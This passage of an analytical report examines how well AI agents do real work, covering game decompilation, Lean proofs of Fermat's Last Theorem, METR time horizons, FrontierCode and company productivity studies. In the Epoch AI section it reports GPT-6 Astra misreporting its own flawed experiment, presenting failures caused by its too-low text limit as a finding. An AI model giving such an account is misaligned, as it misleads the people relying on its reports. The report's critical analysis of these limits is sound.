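A match on a single function guarantees slightly less than a match on the whole program, because the function could still call the wrong function. The linker sets the addresses of called functions when it joins the compiled pieces, and a simple comparison skips those bytes. The decompilation project tangOS uses a second check that reconstructs the linked bytes to catch this error.

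### What agents changed

Encounter, the pseudonymous administrator of decomp.dev, wrote that decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years (reported in Koebler 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). In autumn 2026, projects on GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo: Combat Evolved reached major milestones. TechSpot attributes many such headlines to five or six years of volunteer work, with AI mainly finishing the last part, where projects used to stall. Nobody seems to have counted the volunteers' hours, so these cases can't show how much AI sped up the work.

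Other projects relied on agents for more of the work. Willison reports that the developer decompiling the Nintendo 64 game Snowboard Kids 2 progressed much faster after switching to Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes a new project on a 2001 Game Boy Advance game with unusually long functions. The project had matched 51% of the game's code with Claude Code and help from two other people.

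The largest effort was on Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009. One developer ran 17 agents, which produced a playable game. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 83% of the functions match. The matching share of the code may be lower, because long functions are harder to match. The 500 billion tokens are more than six times what the agents used on Bun before its merge, even including text re-read from a cache.

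Results on SRE-Bench suggest that the skill extends to programs the models have never seen. The benchmark uses private programs and asks models to reverse-engineer compiled software without its source code. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the challenges in one attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI figures reported in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026).

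### Why decomp.dev closed its index

decomp.dev, which started in 2024, listed decompilation projects and showed how much of each game was finished. On 15 October 2026 Encounter announced that it was closing. Koebler's headline says AI had made the work too easy, but the statement itself is less hostile to AI. Encounter wrote that AI can speed up decompilation significantly, given guidance and code review, and that what had broken was the "community aspect".

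People had been copying unfinished decompilation projects, completing the copies with AI and contributing little or nothing to the originals. Others raced to release barely working ports (versions for other machines) of games that volunteers were still decompiling. It had also become impossible to keep track of which projects were led by people. The progress bars had motivated volunteers when every fraction of a percent took effort, but now they encouraged people to use up AI tokens just to raise the number.

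Encounter also said that decompilation was mainly for research into how the games work. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports the complaint that people who make instant PC ports do not understand the code. The byte comparison can't show whether anyone understands the code, because compiling normally discards the programmer's names and comments, so a function full of meaningless names can match perfectly. The Snowboard Kids 2 developer, whom Willison quotes, wants a match to look like something a programmer of that era would plausibly have written, and only a person or another model can judge that.

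The site accepts no new projects, but Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) says the site will keep its records of existing ones.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematical proofs have a checker too. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. A very small theorem in Lean looks like this:

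```
theorem double (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by omega
```

The text between the name `double` and the `:=` is the statement that adding a whole number to itself doubles it. The rest is the proof, which here uses `omega`, a procedure that searches for proofs in simple arithmetic. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks what `omega` finds, and accepts it only if every step follows from the kernel's logical rules, a few axioms and theorems it has already accepted. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a search procedure or a language model wrote the proof.

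The hard part is formalizing proofs, which means writing them in a form Lean can check. Published proofs skip obvious steps and cite earlier results, but Lean needs every step. Much of the earlier mathematics is also missing from Mathlib, the library of checked results that most mathematicians using Lean build on. A writer can leave a gap by typing `sorry` in place of a proof, so anyone judging a Lean project has to check for gaps.

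### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which ran to 129 pages, in 1995. The agents had to write a simplified version of his argument in Lean, so they did not need to discover a proof.

Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. They ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, occasionally told them what to prioritise. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that a small team launched the run and that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

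Anthropic doesn't say how much the work cost. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, almost nine times as many as the agents that translated Bun wrote before that translation was merged. A rough guess is that the bill was around $1.4 million, assuming that token prices and the ratio of tokens read to tokens written were similar to those for Bun.

Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well, much as Cursor's first agents had. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University built. Every theorem is a card in a shared tree. An agent facing a hard theorem can post the smaller statements it needs as new cards for other agents to prove, and prove the theorem assuming they are true. Each proof compiles against only the statements beneath it, not their proofs, so no agent has to wait for another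 to finish.

This method is vulnerable to false statements, because any work that relies on one is wasted. Other agents usually checked each statement before work on its proof began. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma, but before work on the proof started, another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

The agents badly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for finishing one major theorem, but they finished it that evening. Another step that they expected to take weeks took two hours and 16 minutes.

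The platform had checked each card separately, so the team then recompiled everything as a single project. That build would have failed if the proof had a gap or used any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and an independent version of the kernel, written in Rust, also accepted the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, compiled the code too. He writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena, that his own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

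### The five-year project

Buzzard already had a grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The two projects had different aims:

| | Claude's proof | Buzzard's project |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | funded from October 2024 to September 2029 |
| Goal | a complete proof from the axioms | for this phase, reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s |
| Route | the 1990s argument, with major results in restricted forms | a modern argument, with more general results |
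| Who checks changes | Lean and other agents | Lean and human reviewers |
| What happens to the code | stays in its own repository | general parts move into Mathlib |

The ratio of five years to 11 days, about 166, is not a speed-up factor because the two projects differ in scope and purpose. Claude proved deep results that Buzzard's project plans to assume for now, but Buzzard's project also aims to build something other mathematicians can use. Buzzard says in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that he and several collaborators spent most of 2025 on a result known since the 1960s. He did not logically need it yet, but he wanted some of the main objects in the proof to be in Mathlib. Nobody has timed experts who were trying only to produce a proof that the checker accepts.

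Buzzard called Claude's proof an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". He also plans to finish his own.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them all, in several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

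According to Xena, the company Axiom Math had announced a Lean-checked proof of the classification by November 2026. The statement its system proved is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean code. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, the comparison would be with experts formalizing a finished proof, not with the mathematicians who found the proof over decades. No team of experts had formalized this one.

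The more serious difficulty is knowing exactly what Axiom's system proved. Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Xena gives the example of a Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

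Someone who knows Lean can spot that mistake in seconds. The statement of the classification is much harder to check because it needs a definition of every group on the list, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic ones. The file with Axiom's statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

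Xena considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. If the list left out a group, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. The argument is good, but a definition loose enough to let in extra groups might still leave a provable theorem. A few specialists can feasibly read the 5,600 lines, which is far less work than reading the proof.

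Other formal proofs don't prove what readers might assume. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code in about 38 of those 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

### Bugs in the checker

Lean is software, and it has had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in which Lean's ordinary evaluator and its compiled code gave different answers for the same piece of text. The mismatch allowed a proof that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and a contradiction can be used to prove any statement. Lean's developers merged the main fix within about three hours of the report and the rest within five days.

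Proofs that rely on compiled code normally carry an extra axiom, so checking that a proof uses only the three standard axioms should catch them. Anthropic ran that check, and a false proof could get through only if both kernels had a bug. The remaining risk that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is wrong is therefore very small.

### Code that nobody wants to maintain

A proof can pass the checker and still be hard for other people to use. In February 2026 a company called Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on how densely spheres can be packed, which a human team was already working on. According to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), the human team found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and wrote their own, still with a lot of help from AI.

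Anthropic published a comparison, written by Claude, of its Fermat proof with Buzzard's. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of one in another file, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The code has no comments, and over 900 files exceed Mathlib's length limit. A clean build takes nearly six hours on 96 cores.

Updating the proof to a newer version of Lean changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 needed individual repair. This is an unusually direct measure of how much work it takes to maintain an AI-led project. Some of the duplication in the proof comes from Prove2Me, because agents proved each card in isolation. This design let dozens of agents work in parallel, but it also made the result hard to reuse.

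Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formal proofs were now robust enough to build on, and a month later he and six colleagues wrote that the Fermat code probably has little lasting value. Both statements can be true, because Claude's agents successfully built thousands of theorems on top of one another, but a mathematician who wants a general version of one of those theorems won't find it in the code. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers it follows. Asher found no mathematical errors, but some of the results apply only to the special curves that the proof needs.

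Avigad and colleagues argue that a guarantee of correctness alone adds little when nobody seriously doubted the theorem, but much more when the result is new. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came with a written proof that Avigad and colleagues call mostly incomprehensible. The Lean version still left little doubt that the solution is correct.

### The human work underneath

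The Fermat proof follows a 1995 account by three mathematicians and relies on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines. Of about 60,000 files, the agents adapted 106 from Buzzard's project and another human-led one. That small share may understate how useful a worked-out plan was.

Agents have likewise finished decompiling games that volunteers had worked on for years, using tools that volunteers had built. One of those tools is objdiff, by a developer who uses the name encounter.

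Even so, the agents did more than copy. The Modern Warfare 2 developer's agents had to write C code that matched the compiled game, and Claude's agents had to build much of the mathematics behind Fermat's Last Theorem that Mathlib lacked.

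## Work judged by expert reviewers

Code can pass every automatic check and still be code an engineer would refuse to keep, as happened with Math, Inc.'s sphere-packing proofs. METR looked for the same problem in ordinary software using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. An agent solves a task there if its change passes the project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the passing changes made by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. This estimate adjusts for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions.

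If the same held for a model that scores 60% on the benchmark, it would produce an acceptable change for only about 30% of the bug reports. METR doesn't present this as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Human contributors can revise a change after reading the maintainers' objections, but the agents had no chance to. One round of comments might have made many of the rejected changes acceptable, though a person would have had to write those comments.

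### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes human experts when a model completes it half the time. It is based mainly on tasks that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR gave AI agents and people with relevant expertise the same tasks, drawn from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and from 66 new, shorter tasks, and timed the people.

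METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded as the length of a task, as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, explains in a reanalysis on LessWrong. If nobody succeeded, METR uses an estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. This is an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length:

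P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the expert's time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

A 50% chance is too low for most employers, so it helps to read off other points on the curve. In another version of the 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which makes b about 0.86. For a model with a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, the curve then gives these chances:

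| Time an expert needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 90% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 200 hours | 20% |

The ratio of five comes from models of early 2025, so the table only illustrates how gradually success declines as tasks get longer. A model with a one-week horizon would still fail one in five tasks that take an expert a day, and would sometimes finish a task that takes five weeks.

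A model with a 40-hour time horizon usually finishes the tasks it can do much faster than a person would. The horizon doesn't mean that the model could do half of an engineer's job, because an engineer's week includes vague requests and code that colleagues have to accept. In 2025, METR found that performance was much lower on less structured, "messier" tasks. A worker who succeeds half the time is also much less than half as useful as one who always succeeds if an expert has to spend time telling good results from bad. Automatic tests do this without an expert, so time horizons are a better guide to tasks that come with such tests.

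### Long tasks and estimated times

Measuring how long people take gets harder as tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest, probably because of the cost. Paying three people $100 an hour to attempt a 40-hour task costs $12,000, and failed attempts don't count toward the average.

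METR also had too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. In *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong critic counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon a lot. A company could try to get those extra successes by training on similar problems. The critic was describing an earlier task set, but the problem persisted after METR enlarged it. The horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the models had solved nearly all the benchmark's tasks. Once a model does that, its results can't show how much harder a task would have to be for the model to fail.

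ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human times affect the results. The doubling time, or how long it takes the best horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. An error that lengthens every task by the same factor lengthens every model's horizon by that factor too, so the trend stays the same. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of successful experts understate the difficulty of a task that many experts fail.

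The trend is therefore more reliable than the level, but a comparison with expert engineers depends on the level. A factor of 2.3 in either direction turns a 40-hour horizon into a range of 17 to 92 hours. ErnestScribbler also notes that the trend could be off if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and asks METR for the data needed to check.

The tasks also don't get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption of a steady rate. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, the difficulty for AI hardly increased, while elsewhere it rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling of the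 horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues wrote in METR's next update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

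At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The seven-month doubling that METR reported for 2019 to 2025 gives only 3.3-fold growth. In January 2026, Cotra estimated that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A working week is near the top of that range. The task sets differ, and a week is a rough figure because many of the human times are estimates. Still, the evidence for rapid progress on this kind of task is strong.

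METR also gave models tasks without checkable answers, and they did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, and its employees considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

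"Useful" is a threshold, so the first result doesn't show whether the best designs were worthless or one revision short of usable. The threshold is also high, because METR's researchers design evaluations professionally and probably reject many of one another's ideas. A fair comparison would require knowing how often the same graders find a colleague's first draft useful.

A plausible cause of this pattern is that developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. That works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the result, but it is much harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Budget NanoGPT, the speedrun task METR gives models before release, is scored by time, while the design of an evaluation has no similar measure. Choosing what to test is also a large part of AI research, whose acceleration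 METR examined in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has a benchmark called FrontierCode that tries to measure directly whether a project's maintainers would merge a code change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent receives a copy of a project and one issue to resolve, then works alone in a container. Many coding benchmarks use the same basic set-up.

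For the current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They deliberately left the instructions incomplete, as a user's request would be. Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent has to write a faster version of part of a Python library for working with networks. Those instructions list which features to leave out, explain how to treat odd inputs and require a 5,000-fold speed-up. An agent that follows them carefully hardly has to guess what the user wants.

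Grading combines held-out tests with a rubric, a list of criteria that the maintainers wrote. The criteria cover the following, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*:

- whether the change works
- whether the agent's own tests are any good
- whether the change stays within the scope of the request
- style and the project's own conventions

Some criteria are blocking, so a change that fails one scores zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Suppose a bug is reported in one part of a program but also exists in a neighbouring part. An agent that fixes only the reported part might pass all the project's tests and still get zero, while one that fixes both parts but ignores the project's naming conventions might get 80%. Cognition calls the first kind of failure a lack of thoroughness and made it a focus of the new version.

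Claude Opus 5.5 did best in October with 45.5%. Every model Cognition listed did worse than on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost since version 1.1 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 | 47.5% |
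| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 26.1 | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 | 44.2% |

SWE-2 ranked third among the eight models on the old version and sixth on the new one. In the new version, the model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The gap between the best and worst of the eight grew from 11 points to 28, so weaker models seem to keep up on smaller changes but fall behind on larger ones. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its own comparison.

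The 45.5% is an average score, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Changes that fail a blocking criterion score zero and the rest can earn less than full marks, so the share that passed the blocking criteria is at least 45.5% and probably higher. But a maintainer might still ask for revisions to a change that scored 70%.

The standard may also be stricter than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding subtle faults in the merged code. In one case, an agent running those checks found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project after people confirmed it. So some code that human experts wrote and other experts accepted would presumably lose marks too. To measure the gap between AI and experts, researchers would have to give the same incomplete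 instructions to engineers who know the project and grade their first attempts the same way.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI ran a narrower test with a standard that is easier to interpret. It gave models the work its own staff do and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

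The tasks in an earlier round fell into five categories and included graphic design, planning research projects, coding and data analysis. Models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would hand over a task to a model only at 100%, and it would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it.

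The models may have met the easier criteria, so the 65% doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. For example, they could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work involving judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment had a more serious kind of fault. The model set too low a limit on how much text the tested AI systems could write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the systems' abilities. The code presumably ran without errors, and tests would not have caught the mistake. Someone who understood the experiment had to notice that the limit had caused the result.

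Other faults depend more on the grader. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, but the model included so much information that the result was hard to read. A staff designer given the same request made a clean, simple chart. Most readers would probably prefer the designer's version, but another employer might have accepted the model's for an internal document.

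The average also understates progress, because Epoch AI removes a task from the set once models can do it. It removed a basic chart-making task when Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. The average over the remaining tasks will therefore stay below 100% however many tasks models learn to do. The number of tasks Epoch AI has handed over to AI would be a better measure of how much labour AI has replaced. In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task.

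### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a broader test of the same kind, covering freelance work such as 3D modelling, architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. People compare each AI deliverable with one that a paid professional made for the same brief, and count it as a success if it is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out less than a year earlier. Most of this work isn't software, so the low rate is weak evidence of how AI compares with software engineers.

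Two of its results do bear on how to measure engineering work. Models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals longer, so a time horizon would be meaningless for these projects. Models finished some long jobs in minutes and failed at others that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. The Center for AI Safety accepts that a task's length is a fair guide to its difficulty in coding, where METR uses it.

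The center also tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent that opened both deliverables and compared them. It tuned the agent on older models until its success rates matched those from the human judges, then used it on two newer models. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. But the AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for comparing models.

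### How far to trust the reviewers

Expert review takes so much work that samples are usually small. A model with a true success rate of 45% could easily score anywhere from 31% to 59% on 50 tasks. Gaps of a few points between the best models may therefore be chance, even though giving every model the same tasks removes some of the noise. With 1,000 tasks the range would narrow to about 42% to 48%, but at FrontierCode's 40 hours per task, writing them would take maintainers 40,000 hours, which would cost $4 million at $100 an hour.

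The objection that reviewers judge by taste is weaker than it seems, at least for software, because a contributor who ignores a project's conventions, even arbitrary ones, makes the code harder for everyone else to change. FrontierCode also limits the effect of taste by separating faults that would block a merge from those that only lower the score. Conflicts of interest are a bigger worry. Cognition sells an agent and benefits from a test that shows coding is far from solved, and Epoch AI's staff were setting the standard for their own replacement. Having outsiders grade the work without knowing whether a person or a model did it would address much of this problem.

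Automatic tests have none of these problems. They are easy to repeat, give the same result every time and can check thousands of details that a tired reviewer would miss. They may be all the owner needs for a program that nobody else will maintain, such as Rašić's browser. For shared code, METR found that maintainers would refuse about half of the changes that passed automatic tests. That finding is hard to dismiss, though it needs repeating with the models of late 2026.

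The scores also leave out how long it takes to repair rejected work. Suppose Epoch AI counts an agent's draft as a failure on a task that takes an engineer eight hours by hand. If the draft needs an hour of review and two hours of repair, the engineer finishes in three hours, a speed-up factor of 2.7. If the repair takes nine hours because the agent misunderstood the problem, the engineer spends ten hours, and the factor is 0.8.

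## Output and releases inside companies

A software change is worth nothing to a company until somebody has written, reviewed, merged and released it and customers use it. Time that agents save at one step can be lost at the next. Most trials and benchmarks stop at writing or review, so evidence on merging, release and customer use has to come from companies. That evidence is harder to interpret, because companies don't randomly assign who uses AI, and several of those that publish figures sell the tools.

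### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit their use.

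It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. New staff don't explain the rise, because the 246 developers who were active in both periods increased their output slightly more than the average.

The doubling alone doesn't show that AI caused it, since a company that announces a target may get more pull requests for other reasons. Early adopters of AI already produced far more than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. The developer's output grew 1.5-fold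 and theirs 1.2-fold, so the estimated effect of AI is a 1.5/1.2 = 1.25-fold increase.

The method assumes that, without AI, the two groups would have changed in the same way. Output was roughly flat before most developers took up AI, which supports the assumption. But the method can't detect whether a developer also resolved to work harder in the month they started using AI.

Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%. The gain grew with use, and by April 2026 output was about 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once. AI may have caused some of that too, for instance through better models or automatic reviewers, so He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure depends on the method. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption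 at 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the usual 5% level. These methods probably understate a gain that grows over time, but the evidence that AI raised output is stronger than the evidence for how much.

The gains were also uneven. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use may partly result from high output, because people who ship more code also use more tokens. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown that METR measured on mature open-source projects in 2025.

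### Did the extra pull requests contain extra work?

The engineers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. New features and bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall. Developers were active about one day more per month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

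These checks are good evidence that people produced more code for real purposes, but they don't show how valuable the code was. Nobody could tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

Model bills were small compared with salaries. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, the equivalent of about eight and a half hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. But spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, and these figures exclude Cursor and the time people spent reviewing.

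### Review became the narrow point

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by reviewing differently:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

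Changes the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of the same size by the same author. They drew more comments but no more rounds of revision. This could mean that reviewers had more to read and the code was no worse, but the labelled changes may also have been harder.

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly, which is mildly reassuring. But the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold. The share fell because pull requests as a whole rose about 1.8-fold. A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault and trace it to the right change. The data don't cover outages, customer complaints or how hard the code has become to modify, so He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

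The effect of losing human review depends on what the automatic reviewers catch. Anthropic ran its Claude reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of these bugs, so that is a real gain. But both kinds of reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds, and a company that replaces people with AI review would also miss any bugs that only people would have noticed.

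The same shift is visible in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a share that has hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight points lower, though that gap disappears when the calculation weights contributors. For "fleet operators", the contributors who rely most heavily on agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. Their work was therefore already getting less review than other people's before they used agents.

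### From code to releases to users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). At the 180% maximum, there was about 2.2 times as much coding activity per release as before (2.8 divided by 1.3).

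Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how a 2.8-fold rise in coding activity could lead to only a 1.3-fold rise in releases. If we treat the rise in coding activity as a speed-up, the two figures fit a job in which coding takes about 36% of the time and nothing else gets faster. That share is believable, and close to the 40% in the worked example of a 100-hour job.

Teams may instead have put more into each release without releasing more often, in which case users got more than the 30% implies. Or much of the new code may have been work that nobody would have bothered with before. Downloads can't easily distinguish these explanations, because they depend on users' attention as well as the software's quality. If every company doubled its output, people would not have twice as much time to use it. Flat downloads are a reason not to equate code with value to users, but they don't prove the code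 was useless.

He and colleagues had no comparable figures for releases or customers. A company that doubled its pull requests might therefore have doubled the benefits or gained hardly any, and its managers could not tell which from the number they had chosen as a target.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The largest published increase is from Anthropic, an AI laboratory. It says its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before agents became useful, and that by May Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another, which makes some difference because output per engineer was flat until it began to climb in 2025. The eightfold figure is also an average, so a few people with very large output could account for much of it, although Anthropic writes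 of "the typical engineer".

Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic also sells Claude to people who want the same increase in output. The company itself warns that lines of code overstate productivity, though by how much is an open question.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work it out. He wanted the researcher speed-up, meaning how many times faster every researcher would have to do everything, without AI, to be as useful as they are with it. Kwa starts from a standard model in economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

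Y = C^β × W^(1−β)

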